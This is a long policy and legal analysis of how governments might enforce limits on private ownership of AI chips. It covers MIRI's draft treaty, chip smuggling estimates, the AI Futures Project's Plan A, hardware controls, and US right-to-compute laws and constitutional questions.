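The first reason depends on numbers that nobody has. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* that about a million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips would remain unaccounted for after a thorough attempt to trace their owners. Most of these probably belong to companies, but if even 1 percent do not, that is enough for nearly 600 clusters of 17 chips. The second reason is weaker for private owners than for companies, since someone who works alone has no colleagues to report them.

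Under Article VI, the agreement's technical body would track each new AI chip from the factory until someone installs it in a declared cluster. Taken literally, this means no new chip could go to a private home, yet Article V lets people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside declared facilities. Article VI also gives sales within member countries a "presumption of approval", so the drafters may have meant to let private people keep buying new chips, with the technical body authorizing and tracking each sale. In that case the body would in effect have a register of new chips, although the drafters rejected a register for loose chips in general.

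On the stricter reading, the freedom to own a few unmonitored chips would gradually disappear. The notes on *If Anyone Builds It* put the life of an AI chip at only a few years. An owner with 16 H100s could lawfully use them until they failed or became too slow to be worth running, but could not replace them. This would solve much of the problem of finding small clusters, since there would be fewer untracked chips every year.

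### How small a cluster can be before it disappears

Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory wrote *How to Catch a GPU* to find out the smallest hidden cluster that authorities could still find. They took enforcement measures from eight earlier works, including MIRI's draft, and grouped them into three tasks: ensuring that monitored chips are used within the rules, tracking newly made chips, and finding existing chips outside the system. They then considered whether the measures for each task would still work as the forbidden clusters became smaller.

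They conclude that the first two tasks remain possible at small sizes. Inspectors can monitor chips individually, and so few factories make AI chips that governments could halt production if tracking failed. Finding existing chips would fail first. But if governments controlled all new chips, they would need to find existing ones only once, when the agreement began.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared how data centers of different sizes look from outside, using equipment makers' data sheets, a US survey of commercial buildings and estimates of how many data centers exist. They found that cooling equipment was the best clue for identifying data centers in satellite images.

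| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Where else such cooling is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plants | Much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Packaged air conditioning | 43% of US commercial buildings |

A data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters. Only 3 percent of US commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside a building that small would stand out. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-meter shipping container and has no distinctive exterior features. Its power use isn't distinctive either, because millions of mid-size US businesses have similar loads. Koopmanschap and Barten did not examine anything smaller, but a private owner's 17 chips would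 be even harder to detect.

They also cite a test of a program that Joshua Clymer built to recognize data centers. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, including a small university cluster. From this they put the limit of detection at roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents for a site that nobody is hiding. They think even a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 could escape notice if somebody were hiding it.

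Four missed sites are weak evidence for a general limit. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure of 10,000 rests on a single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites with secret methods. Their study also excludes consumer GPUs, so it doesn't show whether someone with a room full of gaming cards would be found.

Tracing AI chips to their owners seems to work better than looking for the buildings that hold them. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, more than three-quarters, to the companies that own them. It identified the buildings that hold about 15 percent of the chips, in a project that looked only for large sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, had already recommended tracking chips instead of data centers. A site with 5,000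 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, and about 500 data centers worldwide already have capacities above 10 megawatts, so electricity use alone would probably not identify such a site.

### Hidden state programs and private owners

Scher and colleagues also think intelligence services can probably find sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, so the two accounts don't conflict on the numbers. For anything smaller, they rely on domestic authorities, who can require reports, demand sales records, question suppliers and open criminal investigations. Koopmanschap and Barten include some of these methods but expect them to weaken as clusters shrink, because small sites employ fewer people and leave fewer records. The drafters' own ratings show the same decline.

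The figure of 10,000 therefore matters most where the local authorities don't want to find hidden chips. A government that secretly kept 5,000 H100s could finish a forbidden training run in little more than two days, and its own police would not investigate. Other countries could request a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site within 24 hours. But Scher and colleagues would limit these to 20 per country per year and require the Executive Council's consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory.

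Someone with 20 H100s at home would need about 19 months for a forbidden run, and their own government would want to stop it. Twenty challenge inspections a year are far too few to search for small clusters, so foreign inspectors would be very unlikely to come to a private house. After day 100, the drafters would have foreign inspectors concentrate on secret state projects while domestic authorities looked for clusters of 16 to 100 chips.

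In a forum post, *Is a pause enforceable?*, Koopmanschap and Barten write that a halt to AI development seems enforceable as long as a dangerous training run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. That condition doesn't account for how long a run can last, and even 100 H100s could finish a forbidden run in under four months. To enforce a ban at that level, governments can't rely on satellites and power records. They need domestic police work, and each government has to trust that the other's police are really trying.

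### Evidence from chip smuggling

The closest real test is US export law, which has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Scher and colleagues write that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Epoch AI has since estimated more carefully that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The middle estimate is about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's.

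Epoch AI combined two estimates of smuggled chips. The first started from criminal charges and press investigations, which together describe diverted or missing chips equivalent to almost 300,000 H100s. The researchers lowered this figure to account for allegations that might be false and raised it to account for undiscovered smuggling. The second multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by their likely sales. The two methods gave middle estimates of 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents.

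The range is so wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumed that authorities and journalists had found about a quarter of it, but allowed for anything from 10 to 80 percent. It based these figures partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, so the most important assumption in the estimate is an informed guess. Earlier estimates are broadly consistent with Epoch AI's. The think tank CNAS estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, and an analyst at the publication ChinaTalk estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025.

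In October 2025, a Houston company, Hao Global, and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling and illegal exports, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. The case involved at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and the government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash. It covered more than 7,000 chips, including attempted exports, according to court documents described in CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China*. Epoch AI reports that, according to the plea agreement, only 1,776 are believed to have reached China.

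The case illustrates several of MIRI's tools. In February 2025, export officials seized a shipment in Atlanta whose papers misdescribed the contents. CyberScoop reports that an undercover agent also observed a warehouse in New Jersey, where an employee told investigators about the instructions staff had received. Much of the evidence came from the movement of the goods, so chips that stay in one place would not produce it.

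In a much larger case, prosecutors allege that several people diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers from the American company Supermicro. Epoch AI estimates that these servers contained about 80,000 chips. The Commerce Department had stopped shipments to one of the buyers long before the charges became public. One broker has pleaded guilty, and the company's co-founder denies the charges, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. In October 2026, after an FBI investigation, officers arrested the owner of a California technology company on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer Servers* (2026). No court has yet tested those allegations.

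These cases involve thousands of chips or more, but small deals are sometimes discovered too. Epoch AI's list of cases includes a college student with six of Nvidia's older A100 chips and a merchant in Shenzhen with 60. Journalists could find sellers like these because sellers have to make themselves known to attract customers, while a person who simply keeps 20 chips does not.

Smuggling chips into China is also easier to get away with than breaking a worldwide limit would be. Selling the chips inside China is legal, so American investigators get no help from the police there. Under MIRI's agreement, the United States and China would be the two main enforcers, and sellers could no longer advertise openly in either country. The smuggling figures therefore probably overstate how many chips would escape a limit that both governments wanted to enforce.

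They may understate the problem in another way. Officials can check goods at a border, but the agencies that do so are already short of money. Caleb Withers of CNAS, quoted by CyberScoop, says a single shipment of leading chips can cost more than the annual enforcement budget of the Commerce Department bureau responsible for export controls. Looking for small clusters inside a country would take far more staff, and each success would recover far fewer chips.

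### Penalties for individuals

The draft sets no penalties for private owners and leaves their punishment to national law. A country could fine someone who owns 17 H100s, confiscate the chips or send the owner to prison. The measures that Scher and colleagues list, such as extra monitoring, sanctions and the surrender of AI hardware, are for countries that break the agreement.

Existing American law suggests how severe the penalties might be. Smuggling goods out of the United States carries up to 10 years in prison, and conspiring to violate the main export-control statute carries up to 20 years and a fine of up to $1 million, according to the Department of Justice. Because these laws punish exports, Congress would have to create a new offense for keeping too many chips at home and decide whether it covers owners who miscounted or didn't know that a housemate's chips were included.

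One article of the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would let member countries take "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that "a State or other actor", which could be a private person, is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement. These actions can include seizing chip clusters, sabotaging them with cyberattacks or destroying them by military force. They would have to be necessary and proportionate, and normally a last resort, so merely owning a seventeenth H100 would not justify them.

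The search for small clusters relies heavily on owners coming forward, so the timing of penalties would affect how well the plan works. If the full penalty applied from day 1, an owner who missed the first deadline would have a reason to stay silent. An amnesty until day 100 would remove that reason. The draft has no amnesty, though a government could add one to its own law.

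## Plan A and other proposals that leave personal hardware alone

Governments could avoid most searches of private homes if they regulated specialized AI chips but not consumer hardware. Daniel Kokotajlo and five co-authors propose roughly this in Plan A, a scenario they published in July 2026 as the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. Their previous scenario, AI 2027, predicted that the race between AI companies would end in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. They present Plan A as a recommendation for what governments should do instead, not as a prediction.

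### A slowdown instead of a ban

In the Plan A scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing each other. According to the AI Futures Project, this delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and contributed some text to Plan A, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that companies would go on developing AI under a ceiling on its abilities, which both countries would raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s, the two governments would hold the ceiling at about the level of the most gifted humans while AIs of that level worked on making more powerful ones safe.

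Neither government trusts the other, so each must be able to see where the other's AI chips are. Alexander lists the rules for this in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Chip factories and the companies that buy the chips, such as Google, would register with the government and accept inspections. Buyers would also need permission to resell the chips. Data centers would have to register too, and would need strong protection against cyberattacks to pass inspection. Those that train AI would publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and would need a way to prove which code they were running. Eventually, software on the chips would let either government stop the chips at any time.

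MIRI's threshold depends on how many H100-equivalents an owner has together, while Plan A depends mainly on the type of chip. Plan A is therefore safer for people with gaming computers but could be stricter for someone with a few H100s. As Alexander describes it, factories would sell AI chips only to licensed customers, and the two governments would move existing chips to licensed data centers. The rules he lists include no exemption for small holdings, so a hobbyist who could keep one H100 at home under MIRI's draft might have to send it to a data center under Plan A.

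In practice, the authorities might never look for it. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. At that rate, about 300,000 of today's leading AI chips would be missing, less than a third of Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate. Those chips could form more than 17,000 clusters of 17 chips, each illegal under MIRI's limit.

Plan A allows a gap of this size because the deal is temporary. Alexander reports that the group calculated a government using all its hidden chips for a secret military AI would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. A few chips in a private home add almost nothing to that risk.

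The calculation assumes that progress depends heavily on computing power, and a hidden project would have relatively little. In one branch of the scenario, such a project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. But Plan A would make companies publish their research, which the hidden project could read. To limit what it could learn, companies in the scenario improve their AIs more by adding chips than by finding better methods. MIRI's draft would instead restrict the research.

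Plan A would still limit which models people could run on powerful home computers. After 2030, the United States and China would stop companies from training new open-weight models, which anyone can download. Nobody would hunt for copies already in circulation, so owners could keep running the models of 2030, but newer ones would be available only through companies' data centers. Alexander calls this a genuine cost to freedom. He also doubts that companies would keep giving models away if training one cost $10 billion.

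### When the exemption for consumer hardware would end

Alexander uses price as a rule of thumb for whether somebody owns a regulated chip. He says an H100 costs $40,000, so a cheaper device doesn't contain one. By this rule, phones and laptops don't contain regulated chips, but a regulator would have to classify Nvidia's desktop GPUs for AI work.

The exemption makes sense only as long as people can't train dangerous AI on consumer hardware. At present, slow connections and limited memory prevent this. According to Alexander, the largest successful training run across separate sites reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, and it used dedicated AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers. China's government might barely be able to enlist that many, but it couldn't do so secretly.

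That percentage would fall if the world had more consumer hardware or better training methods. The table starts from Plan A's estimate and shows the share needed for a model as capable as today's best.

| Change from today | Share of the world's consumer hardware needed |
|---|---|
| None | 5–10% |
| Twice as much consumer hardware | 2.5–5% |
| Ten times as much | 0.5–1% |
| Same hardware, methods 27 times as efficient | 0.2–0.4% |

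Plan A has a fallback if production of consumer hardware seems likely to reach about twice its current level. Governments might then limit production through a cap-and-trade system or require a new kind of chip that cannot train AI. They could also do both, by capping the old kind of chip and allowing unlimited sales of the new kind.

When readers of Astral Codex Ten objected to limits on home hardware, another reader replied that the plan considers them only if consumer demand and supply grow rapidly. Alexander suggests that governments might never need the limits unless advanced AI sets off an economic boom. But he also expects consumer hardware to reach twice its current level in the mid-2030s at present growth rates, several years before superintelligence arrives in the scenario, so governments might need the limits even without a boom or very rapid growth.

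The trigger he describes also depends only on hardware production. MIRI's drafters assume that methods become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, they would be 27 times as efficient after three years, and the table shows that this would lower the share of devices needed more than a tenfold increase in hardware would.

Alexander acknowledges that once academic-grade hardware is enough to train dangerous AI, neither country could be sure that the other wasn't hiding a few scattered supercomputers. He writes that some easy measures could delay that point, but preventing it altogether might take "authoritarian-seeming interventions" or a general economic slowdown. He would rather finish the work on safety before then. Plan A can leave home computers alone partly because it has an end date, while MIRI's halt might have to last for decades.

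### Cap and trade, and who would pay

In a cap-and-trade system, a government limits the total amount of something and issues permits that add up to the limit. Companies can buy and sell the permits, so those willing to pay the most end up with them. The European Union uses such a system for greenhouse gas emissions.

A made-up example shows how this might work for gaming cards. Suppose manufacturers would normally sell 150 million cards a year at $500 each, but the government requires a permit for each card and issues only 100 million. The price of a permit rises until the buyers of 50 million cards drop out. If that happens at $200, a card with its permit costs $700. The government collects $20 billion if it auctions the permits. If it gives them to manufacturers free, buyers still pay $700, but the manufacturers keep the $20 billion.

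Real permits would have to count computing power instead of cards, or manufacturers could respond by making each card more powerful. The permits would also cover only new hardware, not the devices people already had.

Alexander describes the measure as a tax, and says people wouldn't need a license to buy a laptop. A tax and a cap are much the same for the buyer, but the difference matters for safety, because a tax sets the price and lets people buy as much as they want, while a cap fixes the quantity. If the danger depends on how much hardware exists, a cap is more reliable, but its cost to buyers is harder to predict. A surge in demand would make permits more expensive, and the people with the least money would be priced out first.

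Plan A uses cap and trade as a regular policy for AI chips and robots. In the scenario, member countries limit growth in production to fourfold a year, and the US cap in 2032 is 5 billion H100-equivalents, hundreds of times the computing power of all the leading AI chips that exist now. Companies would pay for permits and presumably recover some of the cost from their customers. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, report that the proceeds would fund a citizens' dividend, a payment to the public.

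The registration and inspection rules would be cheaper. Alexander guesses that they would raise the price of AI chips by a few percent, while the price of a given amount of computing falls by 30 percent a year. At that rate, the decline would cancel out a 5 percent increase in about seven weeks.

He thinks governments would more likely redesign consumer chips than limit how many a person may own, since people could buy as many of the redesigned chips as they liked. But he doesn't explain how the new chips would distinguish training from other work. Manufacturers could instead limit how fast chips exchange data, which would make it harder to train one model on many of them.

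### The Pause Button

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would let governments halt AI training above a chosen amount of computation. The white paper considers limits on data exchange among other controls on AI chips. Co-author Joep Meindertsma works at the campaign group PauseAI.

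The controls apply at several points from a chip's manufacture to its use, and none involves counting how many chips a person owns. Governments could restrict how many chips factories make and where companies export them. They could also track each chip from owner to owner and require cloud companies to check who their large customers are. Chips could also have built-in limits on how much they calculate or how many can work together.

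Al Ramiah and colleagues give 10²⁵ FLOP for a training run and 10²⁰ FLOP/s for a cluster as examples of thresholds in regulatory proposals. The cluster threshold equals about 100,000 H100s, over 6,000 times MIRI's limit, so it would not affect a private owner. It would also miss many smaller clusters that could reach the training threshold. A cluster of 1,000 H100s, a hundredth of the cluster threshold, could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about eight months at half speed. With thresholds like these, enforcement would have to rely mostly on other controls, including those built into the chips, and these could affect someone with a single H100.

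Under offline licensing, for example, each chip would have a budget of calculations, and its firmware would count how many it had used. Once the budget ran out, the chip would stop or slow down until its owner obtained a new license from the authority. A license could arrive on a physical storage device, so the system would work even for chips that never connect to the internet. Intel already sells processors with features that it can switch on later through firmware. Al Ramiah and colleagues think a firmware version could be ready within a year, but that well-resourced owners might be able to tamper with it or forge licenses.

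With a budget of 10²² FLOP, one H100 running constantly at half speed would need a new license after about eight months. MIRI's draft would also require approval for a training run of that size, but it would let a small owner run finished models indefinitely. A simple counter can't distinguish training from running a finished model, so the chip's owner would need a new license for either. The authority could refuse to renew it, for example if the chip had moved to a prohibited country. The owner would therefore depend on the authority for as long as the chip works, unlike a person under MIRI's limit, who would have little to do with the authorities.

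A more secure design would seal each chip in a tamper-proof box with a second processor that monitors everything the chip does. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect this design to take several years of research. Even then, a developer might get around a per-chip limit by splitting a large training run into many small ones.

Limiting how many chips can communicate would interfere less with small owners. Someone could own any number of chips but not use them as one large cluster. But the method may not work for long. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite DeepMind research in which developers trained comparable models with about a hundredth of the data exchange previously needed. This would also be a problem for Plan A's redesigned consumer chips if they relied on slow connections.

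### Why chips are harder to control than uranium

David Schneider-Joseph, who has advised the US government on export controls for AI chips, argues in *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* that strict control of the world's computing power could create more danger than it removes. He doesn't discuss Plan A, but his argument applies to any system that controls most of the world's AI chips.

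Supporters of chip controls often compare them to controls on uranium, but Schneider-Joseph argues that AI chips are different because they have countless legitimate uses. Large amounts of uranium have two main uses, making bombs and generating electricity, so inspectors can check that it goes only to power stations without knowing what anyone does with the electricity. To rule out dangerous uses of chips, inspectors have to look at what the users are doing. He spent months looking for a technique that would detect only the excessively risky uses and keep the others private, as Shavit had also hoped to do, and concluded that there probably isn't one.

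Other researchers are more hopeful. Ammann and Dalrymple argue in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* that AI hardware could verify how people use it while preserving their privacy. Alexander thinks the monitoring technology for Plan A would take one to two years to develop, and he has recommended grants to organizations working on it. Schneider-Joseph's doubts seem reasonable until somebody demonstrates a working system.

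How much inspections intrude on a person's privacy depends on whose chips the inspectors check. Under Plan A, inspections happen at the data center, so they would affect a person who asks a chatbot for a recipe about as little as nuclear inspections affect someone who uses electricity from a nuclear power station. The plan also calls for consumer AI services to keep no data about their users. A scientist who rents AI chips for a climate simulation would lose more privacy, since inspectors would need to confirm that the work isn't a secret training run. The intrusion would be greatest for someone who owns the chips and keeps them at home.

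Schneider-Joseph also worries that whoever runs the system would have great power, because the controls would be severe and the resource is so important, and might use it to create a permanent authoritarian society. He considers this especially likely while democracy is weakening, and thinks the result could be worse than having no future at all. He thinks the risk from such measures is probably significantly greater than the risk they are intended to prevent, though he offers no figures. He does accept milder controls, including some export restrictions and rules that make sellers verify who their customers are. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement carries some authoritarian risk.

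Alexander replies that the AI race itself is likely to concentrate power, because one company may win and then merge with its government or fall under government control. Plan A aims for 10 to 15 companies in three to five countries with roughly equal AIs. But he admits that a less idealistic government could adopt the ban on open-weight models, which concentrates power, without making companies publish their research, which spreads it. That concession supports Schneider-Joseph's warning. Once a government can control chips, the original plan's safeguards don't bind it unless they are also in law.

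### The comparison with controlled medicines

Some critics called Plan A's chip rules a "global panopticon". Alexander answers that the United States already regulates certain medicines in much the same way. Pharmacies and the companies that make the anxiety drug Xanax or the stimulant Adderall must register and submit to inspections. Each sale to a patient goes into a database that every doctor in the state can consult. The system causes a lot of paperwork, missed prescriptions and occasional crippling shortages. But a month's supply of Xanax still costs $14, and the rules hardly affect most people who don't make, sell or take these drugs.

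He argues that AI chips should be easier to regulate because fewer and larger companies make them. He suggests, as a rough guess, that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th percentile of American industries to the 95th in regulatory burden. His own estimate was from the 40th to the 75th, while a chip expert he consulted said from the 20th to the 95th. He also points out that in January 2026 the Trump administration introduced rules requiring chipmakers to check their customers and their customers' customers, and that the rules drew little public protest.

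The comparison with drug laws is convincing for factories, big buyers and data centers. It is less reassuring for private owners, because drug laws are much stricter with patients than Plan A is with people who own laptops. A patient needs a prescription, the state records the purchase, and possessing the pills without a prescription is generally a crime. The equivalent for chips would be a license and a government record for every private buyer. Plan A avoids this only because it exempts the hardware that ordinary people buy.

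Alexander contrasts these rules with the ban on cocaine, which led to no-knock raids, stop-and-frisk searches and drug-sniffing dogs at airports. Much of that came from trying to find small things that are easy to hide. A limit on unmonitored chips would give the police a similar task, and MIRI's plan includes sting operations, informants and surveillance of the black market. But a limit of 16 H100-equivalents seems unlikely to lead to policing on anything like the scale of the war on drugs, because very few people own enough AI chips to exceed it and the chips aren't addictive.

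The reassurance would disappear if better methods pushed the limit down to a single gaming card. Police would then have a reason to look for illegal hardware in millions of homes. Plan A's reserve measure would still be milder, because it would apply to manufacturers and let people keep the computers they already had. But those computers could still train AI, so the plan would depend on them wearing out before anyone could do much harm with them.

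## Laws that protect private ownership of computing hardware

While MIRI and the AI Futures Project were working out how governments could control AI chips, some American state legislators were trying to make such controls harder to impose. The Montana Legislature acted first with its *Right to Compute Act* (2025), which protects people's ability to "privately own or make use of computational resources for lawful purposes". Those resources include anything that helps people compute, store or send information, from pocket calculators to racks of H100s. The act sets no limit on how many a person may have.

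### Montana's test and its exceptions

Under the act, a restriction that infringes the rights to property and free expression must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to serve a compelling government interest. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) calls this strict scrutiny, the strictest test American courts apply to a law. The government has the burden of proof, which is very difficult to meet.

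Montana defines a compelling interest as one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means. This definition combines two questions that courts normally ask separately: whether the government's aim is important enough and whether the rule fits it.

Montana's act gives four examples of interests that can justify a restriction: requiring a risk policy for critical infrastructure that AI controls, stopping fraud and deception, protecting people from harmful deepfakes, and dealing with nuisances from data centers, which might include noise. None of them concerns dangerous AI research or the number of chips a person owns, but the list is not exhaustive. An earlier draft accepted only interests in "public health or safety". Removing that limit gave the state more possible grounds for a restriction.

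The act does not change intellectual property law or federal law, and its protections bind only the state and its local governments. It also requires a written risk management policy from anyone who lets an AI system make important decisions at a facility such as a power plant. MultiState reports that the original bill would also have required a way to disable the AI's control and return the facility to human control, but legislators removed that requirement.

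Montana's protection for computing hardware is an ordinary statute in the part of the state code on agency actions that affect private property. A later legislature could repeal it or pass a chip limit that overrides it. The act's findings, however, trace the right to the property and free-expression clauses of Montana's constitution. If the state's courts agreed that the constitution protects this right, legislators could not remove it so easily.

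### The sponsors and the other states

The sponsor, Republican state senator Daniel Zolnikov, said there had been "a lot of very bad AI legislation" and that he wanted to show Montana going the opposite way (Pluribus News, *Montana emerges as tech policy leader*). The bill came from the Frontier Institute, a free-market think tank on whose board he serves. In 2023 he passed a law protecting Bitcoin miners, who also run large numbers of chips.

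Zolnikov was objecting to state rules for AI businesses, not to a treaty against superintelligence. Barkley and Chinault, who also support right-to-compute laws, come closer to MIRI's subject in *Right to compute explained*. They expect growing calls to restrict what kinds of computers citizens can have, and give the example of a family that needs special approval because its home server is too powerful. Critics cited in Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* expect the laws to mainly benefit large corporations by making it harder for states and towns to regulate their AI projects.

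The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which writes model bills for state legislators, has published one that is essentially identical to Montana's act, according to the R Street Institute's *‘Right-to-Compute’ Laws May Be Coming to Your State This Year*. It has had little success so far. New Hampshire's House rejected a right-to-compute constitutional amendment in January 2026, after a committee voted 17–0 against it, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *relating to the right to compute* (2025). The House passed an ordinary bill with Montana's test that March. The Senate referred the bill for further study in May, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the right to compute* (2026), and it did not become law.

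Similar bills in two other states, the Ohio Legislature's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* and the South Carolina General Assembly's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), were still in their first House committees in March 2026. Byte Back's *Idaho bill would prohibit AI regulation* describes a broader bill that would have barred Idaho and its local governments from constraining the development, training or use of AI. The Idaho Legislature's *2025 Legislation* (2025) shows no action on that bill after it went to committee in February 2025.

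In April 2025, Arizona passed a law that stops local governments from restricting a person's use of computing power at home, according to MultiState. An Arizona city therefore couldn't limit how many H100s a resident runs at home, but the state still could.

### A 16-chip limit under Montana's test

If Montana itself banned keeping more than 16 H100s without monitoring, the state could easily argue that human survival is an interest of the highest order. It could point to the act's preamble, which mentions industry leaders' concern that some uses of powerful computers may pose a high risk to public safety. It could also use a 2023 survey, cited by Scher and colleagues, in which 38 percent of respondents at top AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

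An owner would answer that this evidence is about superintelligence, not about owning 17 chips. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), when it struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children. California had to show that the games caused harm, and the Court held that "ambiguous proof will not suffice". Yudkowsky and Soares treat uncertainty about how much computing power is dangerous as a reason for a low limit, but under strict scrutiny that uncertainty would count against the government.

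The state's best argument on narrow tailoring is that the limit leaves people free to own any number of chips in a monitored facility and to keep half a million dollars' worth at home. A ban on only dangerous training would be less restrictive, but officials couldn't enforce it without knowing what the chips were doing. Scher and colleagues think that gathering chips into declared facilities is currently the only workable way to monitor them, short of destroying them. The Supreme Court noted in *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015) that a narrowly tailored law need not be perfectly tailored.

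Barkley and Chinault want governments to regulate harmful conduct rather than computing capacity. By that standard the limit is far too broad, because it covers even someone who uses the chips only to simulate the weather. An owner could also propose milder measures, such as registration or home inspections. Scher and colleagues concede that moving the chips might not be strictly necessary if they could be monitored another way. They cite an estimate that secure monitoring built into the chips would take two to five years to develop. Once such monitoring existed, a state would find it very hard to justify making people move their chips.

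A limit in Montana alone would do almost nothing to prevent superintelligence. An owner could move the chips to Idaho, and the big developers in other states would keep working, so a court would probably find that the limit was not "demonstrably necessary". The limit would make much more sense as part of a national or worldwide ban, but that ban would come from federal law, which Montana's act doesn't restrict.

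### Why a federal limit would override the act

The US Constitution makes valid federal statutes and treaties supreme over state law, and Montana's act explicitly leaves federal law in place. If Congress banned unmonitored sets of more than 16 H100s, a Montanan with an unmonitored set of 17 would be breaking federal law even if state law allowed it.

Congress would also need the power to pass such a ban. It could probably rely on its power over interstate commerce, since people buy and sell AI chips across state and national borders. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court let Congress forbid people to grow marijuana at home for their own medical use, even though California permitted it. Treaties can provide another basis. *Missouri v. Holland* (1920) upheld a federal law that carried out a treaty with Britain to protect migratory birds, although Missouri had objected that birds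 were a state matter.

A treaty may not bind private people until Congress passes a law to carry it out. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that Texas did not have to obey an international court's judgment, even though the United States had a treaty obligation to comply, because no domestic law made the judgment binding. MIRI's draft treaty consists of promises by governments, so Congress would almost certainly have to pass a law to carry it out. Scher and colleagues give the example of Congress amending the Clean Air Act to ban ozone-depleting substances after the United States ratified the Montreal Protocol.

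Their other example is the law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention, which prosecutors used against a Pennsylvania woman who had spread irritating chemicals on the car, mailbox and door of her husband's lover. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court threw out the conviction because Congress had not made clear that the law applied to such a local crime. A chip law would therefore need to state plainly that it covers individuals who keep chips at home.

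Montana could still make a federal limit harder to enforce by declining to help. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot order local police to carry out a federal program, in that case background checks on handgun buyers. States that have legalized marijuana largely leave enforcement of the federal ban to federal agents, and a state could do the same with a limit on chips. This would matter most for small clusters, because MIRI's plan for finding them depends heavily on domestic police work.

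### When the government would have to pay for chips

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without "just compensation". A treaty wouldn't remove this protection, since the Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that treaties cannot override constitutional rights. Scher and colleagues treat the clause as a possible way to carry out their plan, since the government could seize chips for a public purpose and pay for them. An owner who objected would normally have to sue for the money while the limit stayed in force.

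Whether the government owes an owner compensation depends mostly on what it requires. If it takes possession of property, it almost always has to pay. If it only regulates how people use their property, courts usually apply the test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), and most owners' claims fail. Courts weigh how much the owner loses, what the owner could reasonably have expected when investing, and what kind of action the government took.

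Requiring owners to surrender chips to the government looks most like a taking. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about a program that made raisin growers set aside part of their crop for the government, the Supreme Court held that the government must pay for movable goods it takes, just as it must for land. Compensation is normally the market value. MIRI's rule would cover all the chips in a set of 17, not just the seventeenth, so someone with 17 new H100s would be owed a little over half a million dollars at mid-2025 prices.

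The government would have a better defense if it banned the chips without collecting them. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court did not require Virginia to pay for cedar trees it had ordered landowners to cut down because they carried a disease fatal to nearby apple orchards. In 2020 a federal appeals court rejected a claim over Maryland's ban on devices that make guns fire faster, partly because owners did not have to hand them over to the government or anyone else. A chip law would be easier to defend on these grounds if owners could sell what they weren't allowed to keep. MIRI's draft makes selling harder by forbidding owners to split up a covered cluster.

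Relocation, which would leave owners with title and remote use, is the most uncertain case. The government could compare it to rules that require people to store explosives in approved places. An owner could answer that losing physical control is a taking even if some rights remain. In *Horne*, the Court ruled for the growers even though they kept a right to part of any profit from their raisins. The government's argument would be stronger if owners could choose among private facilities, and weaker if an official chose the facility and controlled access to it. Even if the owner won, compensation might be modest because remote use would preserve much of the chips' value.

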